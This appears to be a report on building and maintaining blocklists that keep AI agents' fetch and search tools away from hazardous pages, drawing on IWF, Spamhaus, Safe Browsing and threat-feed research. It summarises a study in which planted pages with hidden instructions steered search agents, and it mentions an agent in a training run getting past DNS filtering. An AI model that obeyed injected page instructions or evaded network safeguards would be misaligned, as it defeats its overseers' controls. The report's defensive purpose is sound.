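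Spamhaus gives hacked legitimate sites their own answer codes, such as 127.0.1.104 for a site that hosts phishing, so a mail filter can treat their owners more gently than criminals. It finds these sites by watching internet traffic for spam and signs of infection, not by scanning websites.

According to *URL List*, the IWF's analysts add a page only if its content is criminal under UK law. If the rest of the site is legitimate, they list just the page or image. They list a whole domain only if the entire site is dedicated to such material.

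Passing the legal test doesn't guarantee a listing. Under IWF's *URL List Policies, Procedures and Processes*, staff also consider whether listing the content would cause serious problems for internet users, damage a website owner's reputation or make the imagery more widely available. If they foresee such a risk and can't get the content removed at its source, they may refer the case to a committee of three board members, who are expected to meet within three working days. A list of weapons-relevant sources could need a similar rule, because a listing might draw attention to the source if it became public.

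The law sets the threshold for the IWF's reviewers. Reviewers of technical documents would need a written standard instead, and changing a standard can mean reviewing old decisions again. In October 2025 the IWF began grading images as "exploitative" if they are not criminal but still sexualise or victimise a child. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports that reviewers put more than 72,000 images in the new category in just over two months. The work included reassessing images they had earlier judged lawful.

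### How entries go stale

An entry can be correct when the operator adds it and wrong a few months later.

| What happened | What a re-check finds | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The site closed | No answer, or an empty page | Keep the entry for now and look for a successor |
| Someone else registered the domain | A registration date later than the entry | Review the new site from the beginning |
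| The owner cleaned a hacked site | The harmful page is gone and the rest of the site works | Remove the entry |

Entries for hacked sites need the most frequent checks, because a cleaned site may have customers trying to reach it, and a leftover entry blocks them as soon as the site is clean. An entry for a closed site does no harm until someone else takes over the name, and an expired domain can take about 65 days to become available again. The operator can leave that entry in place and check the registration date from time to time.

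The IWF re-checks its whole list every day and removes an address the day it finds the criminal content gone, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*. A re-check can wrongly conclude that the content is gone when a site is briefly offline or shows scanners a harmless page. An operator can reduce these errors by removing an entry only after several checks from different networks fail to find the content.

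Another remedy is to let entries expire when the activity behind them stops, as most Spamhaus entries do. If the activity returns, Spamhaus lists the domain again. This works for spam because spammers have to keep sending messages, which Spamhaus can detect. A technical document can stay on a server for years without producing any detectable activity. If its entry expired for lack of activity, the document would become available again even though it hadn't changed. For such pages, an expiry date should prompt a review instead of automatic removal.

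Whoever reviews an entry needs to know why the page was listed. A useful record contains the exact address, the date, the criterion that the page met, the original reviewer's reason and the domain's registration date at the time. It can also contain a hash, a short string that software computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so if a listed document's hash is unchanged, nobody has to read the document again. The IWF uses hashes to avoid assessing the same image twice, though changing one pixel changes the hash. Storing hashes also means the operator doesn't have to keep copies of hazardous documents.

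### Lists that keep growing

Volunteers have published ad-blocking lists for years, so researchers can measure what happens when old entries stay. Hashmi, Ikram and Kaafar (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Online Ad-Blocking Blacklists*, compared 15 lists with archived copies of popular websites from 2009 to 2017. They counted each listed advertising or tracking domain once per site for each year it appeared there.

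Sa-blacklist contained 1.25 million domains but produced only about 65,600 matches, or one for every 19 domains. EasyList, the most popular ad-blocking list, produced about 394,000 matches from 13,882 domains, or 28 for each domain. Hashmi and colleagues concluded that most of Sa-blacklist was stale or otherwise useless for these websites. The difference of more than 500 times is too large to be explained by the few years missing from the archived copies of Sa-blacklist, which cover only 2009 to 2013. However, the study looked only at popular websites, so domains that appeared in emails or on small sites would seem useless even if they were still active.

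EasyList has accumulated unused entries too. In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) reviewed nine years of its public change records. Contributors had added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, a net increase of 72,469. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. That figure covers only removed rules, so it doesn't show how long the remaining ones will stay.

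The researchers also tested which rules had any effect. Every day for 74 days in 2018, they visited the 5,000 most popular websites and 5,000 others from the top million. On each site they opened the home page and up to three linked pages, and recorded which rules matched. Excluding rules that only hide parts of a page, 90.16 per cent never matched anything.

A rule may be correct even if it never matched in the test, which visited sites from servers in the United States. It could cover a regional site or a page that is rarely opened. On a list of hazardous sources, a good entry may go years without a match because few agents try to open the page. The operator should therefore use a lack of matches to choose which entries to re-check, not as a reason to delete them.

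Age is an even worse reason to delete a rule. Among the rules that matched at least once, those already on the list when the test began averaged 6.14 matches a day, compared with 0.65 for rules added during the test. One rule from September 2010 matched 748,330 times. Many of the old rules that matched most often are general patterns, such as addresses containing "ads", so entries for individual domains may not stay useful as long.

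Unused rules do slow a blocker down. An iPhone X took 7.4 seconds to prepare a list of 40,000 rules but only 0.24 seconds for 1,000. Snyder and colleagues propose checking common rules before a page loads and rare ones afterwards, which made filtering 62.5 per cent faster and kept over 99 per cent of the blocking. But the first request that matches a rare rule gets through. That is acceptable for an advert, but not for a document that an agent needs to read only once. A list of exact domains needs no pattern matching, so its operator has less reason to accept this risk.

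Removal records can leave it unclear why a site was removed, as with a British police list of pirate websites. According to TorrentFreak's *Police Piracy Blacklist* (2024), police had received more than 4,200 referrals in about ten years and had declared around 2,000 sites inactive. TorrentFreak could not establish whether those sites had closed or had only moved to another domain. Recording moves separately from closures would show which had happened.

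The IWF's list has grown much less than EasyList has. In 2020, the IWF added 591 addresses a day and the list averaged 5,747 addresses. In 2025, it added 1,212 a day, more than twice as many, but the list averaged 6,923, only 20 per cent more. The IWF reported a higher average, 11,488, for 2022.

When a list's size is roughly steady, the average time an entry stays on it is

average stay = entries on the list ÷ entries added a day

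For 2025 this gives 6,923 ÷ 1,212, or 5.7 days. The result is uncertain because 1,212 additions a day would make about 442,000 in a year, while the IWF reports only 260,699 different addresses. It may count an address again each time the content returns. In that case each address spent about ten days on the list in total, still far below EasyList's 3.8 years. Part of the difference comes from the IWF's efforts to have the pages taken down, which an operator that only blocks pages would not make.

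### Requests to remove an entry

Even frequent re-checks miss some mistakes, so domain owners need a way to report them. Spamhaus accepts removal requests for its Domain Blocklist only through the form in its online reputation checker. Submitting the form doesn't guarantee removal, and Spamhaus may block people who use it excessively. It may also soon relist a removed domain if the owner hasn't fixed the cause of the listing.

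The IWF's appeals process developed after criticism. Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation* quotes Mike Godwin, then the Wikimedia Foundation's general counsel, who protested a block. The IWF told him it had already held an appeal on Wikimedia's behalf and that Wikimedia had lost. When he asked who had represented Wikimedia, he got no answer.

The IWF has since revised the procedure. Site owners, hosting companies, victims and internet users who believe they can't reach legal content may all appeal. The IWF's *Content assessment appeal process* sets out a new assessment, then a referral to the police and finally an appeal to an independent inspector. If an appeal succeeds, the IWF removes the address and tells the companies using the list to update their copies. The IWF says the final decision can take up to two months after the last written submissions, which would be a long time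 for a business whose whole domain was on a list by mistake.

A procedure also has to keep track of requests. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* (2019), by the VPN review site Top10VPN and the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, examined requests to British internet and mobile networks to unblock websites. In 2018, 294 of 1,072 requests went missing, and the two organisations believed that 153 of those should have led to an unblocking. Both oppose this kind of filtering, so the figure of 153 may be too high, but the number of lost requests doesn't depend on their judgement. A ticket number and a deadline for each request would let an operator notice such losses.

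### The people who review entries

In 2025 the IWF had 17 analysts who searched for criminal pages and assessed reports, and 14 assessors who graded individual images and videos. Another five people checked the quality of the assessments and reported to a different director, which made it easier for them to criticise the rest of the team's work.

Reviewers assessed 451,210 reports that year, all by hand, according to IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. If the 17 analysts did all of this work, each handled about 26,500 reports, or 121 a day over 220 working days. At five hours of viewing a day, that leaves about two and a half minutes per report, including searching. Analysts can work this fast partly because many of the addresses lead to a single image. A reviewer would need much longer to read and judge a technical document.

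The five-hour figure comes from the IWF's welfare rules, described in *How we protect our people*. Staff who grade images may look at abuse material for at most five hours a day. They take hourly breaks, stop at 4 p.m. and may not work overtime. Counselling is mandatory for everyone who views the images, and a clinical psychologist assesses each of them once a year. Counsellors also meet candidates during recruitment. Weapons-relevant text is probably less distressing than images of abuse, but some material, such as videos of attacks, could call for similar protection.

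Reviewers also need managers, engineers and other support. OpenCharities' *Internet Watch Foundation* lists 75 employees at the charity in the year to March 2025, about twice the number of reviewers and quality checkers. IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* estimates that the reporting hotline and its essential support cost £4.77 million a year. That is roughly £133,000 for each of the 36 reviewers and quality checkers, well above the cost of a salary alone.

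EasyList shows how few people can keep a widely used list going. More than 6,000 people have joined its forum, where anyone can suggest a change, but Snyder and colleagues found that five contributors made 77 per cent of the recorded changes. The typical gap between changes was just over an hour. The study doesn't measure how many hours the five worked, so it can't be used to estimate staffing. The list could fall behind quickly if two or three of the five left.

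Spamhaus mentions a "dedicated team of specialists" without giving its size and claims "extremely low false positives" without giving a rate. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much human work its automation saves or how many harmless domains it lists. The IWF publishes far more about its staff, but its totals don't show how long an assessment takes or how often two reviewers disagree.

### Calculating the number of reviewers

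An operator can estimate its own needs from the number of items and the time each one takes:

analysts needed a day = items a day × minutes each × reviewers per item ÷ productive minutes per analyst

Suppose 200 items arrive each day and two people review every item, each taking six minutes. That makes 200 × 6 × 2 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, of review a day. If an analyst does six hours of productive review a day, the operator needs 40/6 = 6.7 analysts at work each day. To cover weekends with analysts who work five days a week, it needs 40/6 × 7/5 = 9.3 analysts on staff.

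The number of analysts needed depends on how many hours and days each can work. Under the IWF's five-hour limit, the same work takes eight analysts a day, or a team of 11.2 with weekend cover. Holidays, illness and training increase the team further. If each person is available for review on 220 days a year, the multiplier is 365/220 instead of 7/5, and the team grows to 11.1 people at six productive hours a day or 13.3 at five.

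The formula also has to include re-checks, which increase as the list grows. If reviewers check each of 10,000 entries every 90 days, they do about 111 checks a day. At two minutes per check, with one reviewer on each, this adds 222 minutes a day, or 0.6 of an analyst. Daily checks by hand would take far more staff time. If the IWF's staff spent just one minute a day on each of its 6,923 entries, they would need 115 hours a day, or 23 people working five hours each. The IWF has 17 analysts, so software probably does most of this checking.

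### What automated triage saves

Triage means sorting candidates so that reviewers spend their time on the most likely ones. Unsorted reports can take much of reviewers' time. In 2025, the public, police and other outside organisations sent the IWF 153,485 reports, about a third of its total, and only 15 per cent of these led to action. Roughly another one in ten correctly reported a page that the IWF already knew about, which brings the share of correct reports to 25 per cent. In many other cases, the page had no visible content by the time an analyst opened it.

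Software can remove exact duplicates with little risk. It can also set aside empty pages, as long as it checks them again later. Having it predict whether a page is harmful saves more time but introduces errors.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 daily items in the example are harmful, the same 15 per cent as in the outside reports. Suppose also that a program clears 70 per cent of the harmless items but wrongly clears 5 per cent of the harmful ones. About 80 items would remain for the reviewers. The operator could also save time without a program, by asking for a second opinion only on the roughly 30 pages the first reviewer wants to list.

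| Arrangement | Review time a day | Analysts with weekend cover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people review every item | 2,400 minutes | 9.3 | Both make the same mistake |
| A second person reviews only proposed listings | 1,380 minutes | 5.4 | The first reviewer clears a harmful page |
| A program clears some items and two people review the rest | 954 minutes | 3.7 | The program clears 1.5 harmful pages a day |

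The program's error rates are invented, but a 60 per cent saving is plausible because Le Pochat and colleagues' model saved even more on the Avalanche domains.

In this example the program would clear about 550 harmful pages a year, and nobody would know unless someone checked its decisions. If two reviewers read six randomly chosen cleared items a day, they would spend 72 minutes a day and find about 27 of those pages in a year, enough to estimate the yearly total to within about 40 per cent. The operator could then decide whether to make the program more cautious.

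A program could also list the 20 highest-scoring pages each day without review, which would save another 240 minutes of staff time a day. But if one in 100 of those listings were wrong, it would block 73 harmless sites a year, and each might stay blocked until its owner complained. An operator can avoid most of that harm by having people review the pages within a day after the program blocks them. This saves no staff time, but it still blocks the pages most likely to be harmful without waiting for a reviewer.

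## Getting list updates to the browser or agent in time

An approved entry protects users only once their browser or agent can use it. For years, Google's Chrome browser updated a list stored on the user's device once or twice an hour. Many harmful sites were gone before the next update, so in 2024 Google changed the default to have Chrome check unfamiliar pages with a server as the user opens them.

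### Why Chrome stopped relying on a local list

Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) reports that devices used to check for list updates every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. The list was also growing too large for some devices, and others could not always download updates often enough. A list kept on Google's server can grow as large as necessary and include a site as soon as Google finds it.

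Google has described these short lifetimes in three ways. Tabriz (2023), in *Chrome gets a fresh look and new features for its 15th birthday*, first announced the change. According to the passage quoted in a forum thread, *Chrome : Stay secure with upgrades to Safe Browsing*, 60 per cent of phishing domains lasted less than ten minutes. The 2024 announcement refers to the majority of unsafe sites, while Li and Bawa (2024), in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, published the same day, refer to the average malicious site. The last is the least likely to be literally true, because a few sites that last for months would pull the average far above ten minutes.

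None of these posts explains how Google measured a lifetime. The average phishing campaign in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted 21 hours, more than 100 times Google's figure. Both figures could be right if a day-long campaign uses many addresses for a few minutes each, but Google has not published the data needed to check this.

### What the poll interval costs

Suppose Google lists a site the moment it goes live, so the only delay is the wait for the next download. The site stays up for a time L, and each device downloads the list at intervals of T. The site may go live at any point between two downloads.

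If T is at least as long as L, there are two possibilities. With probability L/T, the next download comes while the site is still up, and on average half of the site's life has passed by then. Otherwise the site is gone before the download, and the device was unprotected throughout. The average share of the site's life left uncovered is therefore

(L/T) × 1/2 + (1 − L/T) × 1 = 1 − L/(2T)

If T is shorter than L, a download always comes in time. The average wait is T/2, so the uncovered share is T/(2L).

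| Poll interval | Site up for 10 minutes | Site up for 24 hours | Page up for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25% | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| 30 minutes | 83% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 60 minutes | 92% | 2% | 0.003% |
| 24 hours | 99.7% | 50% | 0.07% |

With hourly downloads, five devices in six would never receive the entry for a ten-minute site while it was up.

Polling more often puts a heavy load on the list provider's servers when there are many devices. Li and Bawa say Safe Browsing protects more than 5 billion devices. If each downloaded an update every hour, Google would have to answer at least 120 billion requests a day, and a five-minute interval would raise that to 1.44 trillion. An agent service that runs its fetch tool on 1,000 of its own servers could poll every minute with only 1.44 million requests a day.

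A live query removes the wait for a download, but not the delay before Google discovers a site. If Google takes five minutes to find a site that lasts ten minutes, a live query leaves half of the site's life uncovered, compared with 96 per cent for a list that devices download every 30 minutes. If Google takes more than ten minutes, both methods miss the site completely.

### The 25 per cent forecast

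Li and Bawa wrote that Google expected live checks to block 25 per cent more phishing attempts. If so, one in five of the attempts Chrome now blocks would previously have got through. Google had made a similar forecast in September 2023, according to a press report reposted in cur.at's *Google Chrome*, so the figure dates from before the rollout.

The forecast is surprisingly low given how quickly Google reports that sites disappear. Suppose that 60 per cent of phishing sites last ten minutes, the rest last long enough for polling to make little difference, and every site gets the same number of visits. With instant detection, the old list would have blocked 45 to 50 per cent of visits. Live checks would block all of them, at least twice as many. A gain of only 25 per cent suggests that many short-lived sites disappear before Google finds them or attract few visitors. The second explanation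 would fit *Sunrise to Sunset*, in which a small share of attacks accounted for most victims.

Google doesn't appear to have published a result that tests the forecast. A year after the rollout, Ackerman and Li (2025) claimed in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that people who use Safe Browsing's optional Enhanced mode are twice as safe from phishing and other scams as those who use Standard mode. They don't explain how Google measured this, and the claim compares two current modes, not Standard mode before and after the change.

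Standard and Enhanced modes both now check Google's list live, so the difference in protection must come mostly from something else. Standard mode blocks only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe, while Enhanced mode also uses machine learning to judge unconfirmed pages. If Enhanced mode really halves the danger, as claimed, then finding harmful pages is still a large problem even when list updates arrive almost immediately.

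### How Chrome checks a page without sending its address

Chrome could simply send Google every address a user visits, but Google would then have everyone's browsing history. Instead, Chrome sends only part of a hash of the address. The check works as follows:

1. Chrome computes a 32-byte hash for each combination of host name and path that could match a list entry.
2. It looks for these hashes in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably safe. If it finds one, it checks the page only against the local list of unsafe sites.
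3. If the page isn't in the Global Cache, Chrome looks for a recent answer that it saved from an earlier check.
4. If there is no such answer, Chrome cuts each hash to its first four bytes, called a hash prefix. It encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them and sends them to a relay run by Fastly, a company that operates servers for other businesses.
5. The relay removes the user's internet address and forwards the prefixes to Google.
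6. Google returns the full hash of every unsafe address that begins with one of those prefixes.
7. Chrome compares these with the full hashes it computed and shows a warning if any of them match.

A four-byte prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values. If there were a trillion web addresses, about 230 would share each value, so Google couldn't tell from one prefix which page the user had opened. Several prefixes sent together reveal more, because few other pages would match both the page's prefix and its host's. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, the software may send the prefixes in separate requests or mix in random ones.

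With the relay, Fastly receives the user's internet address but can't read the prefixes, and Google receives the prefixes without the address. Neither company can link a visit to a user unless they combine their records. Other developers who use Safe Browsing can leave out the relay, but Google then receives their users' internet addresses along with the prefixes.

Under version 4 of Safe Browsing, software allowed any page that didn't match its local list. Under version 5, it queries the server about any page that isn't in the Global Cache, an approach that Google calls "check-by-default". The cache saves many requests, but if criminals break into a site that is in the cache, Chrome still checks that site only against the local list, so users may have to wait for the next download to get the new entry.

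### When the server doesn't answer

If several live requests in a row fail, Chrome stops making them for a while and returns to the local list. It does the same on company networks that block the relay. Version 5 offers other developers three modes. For the two simpler ones, Google's *Local List Mode* and *No Storage Real Time Mode* specify what the software should do when a request fails.

| Mode | What the device stores | When it queries Google | If the query fails |
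|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time | Global Cache, list of unsafe sites and recent answers | When neither the Global Cache nor a recent answer covers the page | Checks the local list |
| Local List | List of unsafe sites and recent answers | When the page matches a prefix on the local list | Treats the page as safe |
| No-Storage Real-Time | Recent answers only | When no recent answer covers the page | Treats the page as safe |

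The fallback in Real-Time mode offers limited protection because the local list contains only hash prefixes, and the software must request the full hash from Google to confirm a match. If that request fails too, the procedure treats the page as safe, even though its prefix is on the list. The local list therefore helps when the relay has failed but the device can still reach Google another way. In a complete outage, the software can block only pages with a saved answer that hasn't expired.

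Google has good reason not to block on a prefix alone, because a harmless page can match one by accident. If a list has 4 million entries and a page has six combinations to check, as in the earlier example, the chance of this is about 6 × 4 million / 4.3 billion, or one in 180. Blocking that many harmless pages would make a browser very annoying to use. With only 10,000 entries, the chance falls to about one in 72,000, so the operator of a small list could use prefixes alone during an outage while blocking almost no harmless pages.

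After an outage, the software may also be slow to catch up. Google's *Request Frequency* sets the rule for version 4. After N failed requests in a row, the software has to wait for

min(2^(N−1) × 15 minutes × (1 + r), 24 hours)

where r is a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. The random part spreads out the requests so that they don't overload a server that has just recovered. The wait is 15 to 30 minutes after one failure and four to eight hours after five. An outage of about four hours is long enough to cause five failures, so some devices could go without an update for up to eight hours after the server is working again.

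### Local copies, DNS lookups and live queries

Safe Browsing uses local copies and live queries. DNS lookups, which Spamhaus uses, are a third way to deliver a list.

| | Local copy | DNS lookup | Live query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, with no network request for most pages | One small request, or none if the resolver has saved an answer | One request, which can delay the page |
| Wait for new entries | Up to a poll interval | Until saved answers expire | Almost none, unless the software has saved an answer |
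| Privacy | Visits stay on the device unless the software has to confirm a match | The list operator can learn which domains people check | Depends on whether the software sends the address, the host name or a hash prefix |
| If the connection fails | The old copy keeps working if it holds complete entries | The software has to allow or refuse the page | The software has to allow or refuse the page |
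| Exposure of the list | Every user has a copy | Outsiders can test one name at a time | Outsiders can test one address at a time, unless the operator restricts access |

Exposing a phishing list does little harm, since most of its sites will soon be gone and few people would want to visit them, but a list of weapons-relevant sources could serve as a directory for anyone who obtained it. Hashing doesn't solve this, because someone can compute the hashes of known domain names and look for matches. If they had 300 million names and a local copy of the list with four-byte hash prefixes for 10,000 domains, every listed domain in their collection would match, along with only about 700 others by accident. Entries for single pages are harder to guess but not secret. An operator who wants to keep such a list confidential should hold it on its own servers and answer queries only from software it has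 approved.

A live query is also easier for an agent service than for a browser maker. If the fetch tool runs on the service's own machines, the service already has the address of every page the agent requests, so checking each address against a list on the same network reveals nothing new. The check would add little to the time the agent already spends waiting for pages to download and for the model to process them.

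### Filtering search results before the model reads them

In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok, would keep harmful sites out of their answers. They took 100 phishing, malware and other harmful sites, most of them already in public threat databases, and used words from each site as a search query.

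About 47 per cent of the responses involved a harmful site, and 34 per cent cited one in the answer itself. Excluding answers that warned the user or pointed to the genuine site, the second figure falls to 24 per cent. The researchers wrote the queries to match harmful pages, so these rates don't apply to ordinary searches. Still, the products in these tests often failed to exclude sites listed in a public database, and checking the search results against it would have caught many of them.

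Asking about an address directly was riskier than searching by keyword. The researchers queried ChatGPT Search with each of 53 harmful addresses that had previously appeared only in its list of sources. It cited 34 of them in its answers, 18 without a warning. A filter that covers only search results would miss such cases because the user supplies the address.

Luo and colleagues also built a defence that used a language model to check the answer and a separate program to judge the links. It dealt with about 83 per cent of the high-risk responses but labelled 34.42 per cent of harmless addresses as malicious. At that rate, a page of ten harmless results would lose three or four. A blocklist would block a harmless site only if a reviewer had listed it, but it can't catch a malicious site that nobody has found.

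Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, tested how search agents respond when a bad page reaches the model. They wrote 300 test cases, each with an ordinary question and one unreliable page added to genuine search results. The pages contained misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, biased claims or content meant to produce a harmful answer. They ran the cases on 17 language models in three kinds of search agent and measured how often the page had its intended harmful effect on the answer.

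GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rate, 90.5 per cent, in the simplest agent, which searches once and passes the results to the model. Its rate fell to 77.8 per cent when it could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4 per cent in an agent designed for longer research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, at 4.6 per cent in the agent that could choose its own searches. The high rates are partly due to the researchers keeping only cases that had already worked against a small model, and newer models may resist more of them.

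Warning the model in its instructions that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. Using a second model to remove suspicious results roughly halved the bad pages' success rate, although it caught only 44.2 per cent of them. This supports filtering results before the model reads them instead of relying on a warning.

The case for early filtering is even stronger for weapons-relevant text. Further searches can protect an agent from misinformation by turning up pages that contradict it. But they don't make accurate technical instructions less dangerous, and a second source may fill in what the first left out.

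### Checking every fetch and redirect

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already checks a live blocklist before it fetches a page. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the fetch tool sends the host name to Anthropic's server and saves the answer for five minutes. If the tool can't reach the server, the fetch fails. Safe Browsing does the opposite, but refusing the fetch suits an agent better, because an agent can try again later or use another source. A browser that refused every unfamiliar page during an outage would stop billions of people from using much of the web.

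Refusing pages when the list can't be reached also stops users from getting around the list by blocking the connection to it. Claude Code refuses pages in this case, but it has a documented setting that turns the check off. A service that needs to enforce a list against its own users would have to run the check on machines they don't control.

Sending only the host name protects the user's privacy but prevents the list from blocking a single page. Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, a separate product, gives developers finer control. They can supply their own blocked domains, and an entry can cover just one section of a site, such as example.com/blog. The documentation also warns about letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, since a name written with one won't match the ordinary spelling.

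The fetch tool should not follow redirects automatically, because each new address needs its own check. When a server responds with a redirect, the tool puts the new address into standard form, checks it and requests it only if it is allowed. It repeats this until it reaches a page or a set limit, such as five redirects. If it checked only the final address after downloading the page, it would already have any blocked text.

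*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's inspection of the software, found that Claude Code follows a redirect automatically if the host name stays the same. If the host name changes, it gives the new address to the agent, which has to make another fetch, and that triggers another check. This is enough for a list of host names. A list that included single pages would also require checking redirects within a host, because an allowed page could redirect to a listed one on the same site.

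OpenAI's link-safety check works on exact addresses instead of trusted domains. An independent crawler builds an index of public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. The agent can automatically load any address in the index. If an address isn't there, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The check is meant to prevent data leaks, not block hazardous content, so a weapons-relevant page that had been public for years would probably be in the index and pass. The check also keeps new pages from loading automatically until the crawler finds them.

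An agent that uses a full browser can also receive text through frames, which load part of another site inside a page, and through scripts that send the browser to another site. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design for Google's browsing agent that covers both. Before the agent goes to a new site, including through an automatic redirect, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The agent doesn't receive the contents of frames from sites outside the approved set. Chrome launched with a simpler version of these controls. They test relevance rather than hazard, so they could approve a weapons-relevant site for a user who had asked about weapons. A blocklist lookup at the same points would cover the frames and scripts that a simple fetch tool never loads or runs.

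DNS filtering can back up these checks, but it shouldn't be the only barrier. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past DNS filtering.

A new blocklist entry also has to apply to copies of pages that the service has already stored. If the fetch tool caches pages, it should check the list each time it reuses one, or the agent could keep reading a page after the original was blocked. Notes and summaries that an agent saves between tasks need the same check, but they may no longer include the page's address, so the service would have to record the sources of each note to be able to remove the material later.

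## Sharing lists and reports between organisations

No single organisation finds every harmful site, but a blocklist operator can add to its own list by buying other organisations' data, downloading free lists or trading reports. This usually adds many new entries, because the lists that researchers have compared overlap very little. The operator also takes on other organisations' mistakes and their definitions of "harmful".

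### How little lists overlap

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public lists, paid services and Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations shared threat data. The researchers sorted the address feeds into six categories by what the addresses had done, such as sending spam or scanning other computers for weaknesses. In four of the categories, over 97 per cent of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was lowest for scanning, at 73 per cent. Data from 2016 showed the same pattern.

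Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compares two leading commercial providers. Such services cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The licences forbid customers to pass the data on, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at a customer to get access.

Both providers claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 4.0 per cent of the domains linked to those groups appeared in both feeds, along with 2.8 per cent of the internet addresses and 2.5 per cent of the file hashes. The providers use different names for the same groups, and any errors in matching the names would make the overlap look too small. But the researchers treated each entry as valid for 360 days, which made matches more likely. When both providers listed the same item, the later listing came more than a month after the earlier one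 on average, although this result comes from only 44 entries.

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of harmful domains from June 2025. Two of the lists had 55,451 domains in common, but each shared about 2,000 or fewer with the third, and only 665 domains were on all three. The researchers then checked the lists against a week of DNS traffic from a network that serves research and educational institutions. Of the 1.79 million different names that users looked up, about 3,140 were on at least one list, and 30 of those (1 per cent) were on more than one.

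### What low overlap means

If two lists were random samples of the same harmful sites, their overlap would show how many sites each list covers. Suppose there are N harmful sites, list A contains a of them, list B contains b, and m are on both. B should then contain the same share of A's entries as of all harmful sites:

coverage of B = b/N ≈ m/a

In five months of data from 2018, the larger commercial feed contained 13 per cent of the smaller one's entries, while the smaller contained 1.3 per cent of the larger one's. By this formula, the larger feed covered 13 per cent of its targets and the smaller 1.3 per cent, so a customer who bought both would get about 14 per cent.

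The formula underestimates each provider's coverage if the two look in different places. For example, one might serve European banks and the other American factories. Each could find most of the attacks on its own customers and still share few entries with the other. The formula overestimates coverage if one provider copies the other or if both find the same sites because those are easy to find.

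For scanning, Li and colleagues could measure coverage directly with a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records any traffic sent to it. In three months it recorded 20.7 million addresses scanning the internet. All the scanning feeds together contained less than 2 per cent of them, and only about 10 per cent of the heaviest scanners, which probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. The telescope had recorded 85 per cent of the addresses in the feeds, so most of the entries were right, but the low overlap between feeds did mean poor coverage in this case.

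Different definitions probably explain more of the gap between the domain lists. Plonka and colleagues found that list maintainers define "threat" differently. One list blocked a frequently visited domain that another list's maintainer deliberately left open. The lists rarely show why a domain is on them, so when a domain is missing from one list, a user can't tell whether the maintainer missed it or didn't consider it a threat. Definitions also affected counts of malicious domains during the Covid-19 pandemic. ICANN explained that its figures were lower than others' partly because it counted only domains that still worked and had enough evidence against them, which excluded names that speculators had bought and parked.

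In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) looked for public signs of 54 attacks on services such as power and healthcare. Two kinds of source, one of them research by security companies, covered 92.6 per cent of the attacks, which seems to suggest that an organisation needs very few sources. However, the study included an attack only if at least one public source had reported a related sign by the day it happened, and counted it as covered if a source had published anything linked to it, even afterwards. A blocklist needs the particular address that someone is about to open, which is much harder to provide.

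To find out why another list differs from its own, an operator can take a random sample of the entries that appear only on the other list and have its reviewers judge them by its own blocking standard. If most of the entries qualify, the operator had missed them and would gain from sharing. If most don't, merging the lists would block sites it never meant to block.

### How URLhaus collects and checks reports

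URLhaus is an example of an open community that keeps to one definition. abuse.ch runs it with Spamhaus and passes submissions to antivirus companies and other blocklist providers. According to abuse.ch's *URLhaus API*, anyone who logs in can submit a URL. Submitters can hide their names from the public, but not from URLhaus.

URLhaus accepts an address only if it is serving a harmful file when submitted. It doesn't accept phishing pages, adware, links that only redirect to malware, or sites that someone has already cleaned, and it may ban people who repeatedly break these rules. If a site serves malware only to visitors from one country, the submitter can label the address with that country, and URLhaus then tries to fetch the file from there.

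A narrow definition makes reports easier to check, because software can download the file and test it. URLAbuse, another open project, accepts phishing and hacked sites as well as malware. It built an interface that let submitters add entries directly to its verified list, but URLAbuse's *Open URL abuse blacklist feed* reports that this brought in a huge number of false positives. The project now gives access only to people and companies it trusts.

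URLhaus marks each entry as "unknown" until it has checked it, and then as "online" or "offline". Spamhaus describes a real-time feed that sends subscribers a message whenever URLhaus adds, changes or removes an entry. Each removal message includes a note giving the reason, which helps subscribers because a removed entry may have been a mistake, whereas an offline site may come back. Messages are also timestamped, so subscribers can calculate how long an address stayed online after URLhaus listed it.

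URLhaus publishes the same data in several forms, and not all of them suit blocking.

| Output | What it contains | How often it changes | Use for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures for mail filters | Active sites and recent additions | Every minute | Yes |
| Domain list for DNS resolvers | Domains with active malware or an entry from the past 48 hours, except the million most popular | Every 5 minutes | Yes |
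| Rules for network monitoring | Exact addresses that are active or up to 10 days old | Every 5 minutes | Mainly for detecting visits |
| Plain-text list | Every malware address URLhaus has recorded | Every 5 minutes | Possible, but also meant for searching old logs |
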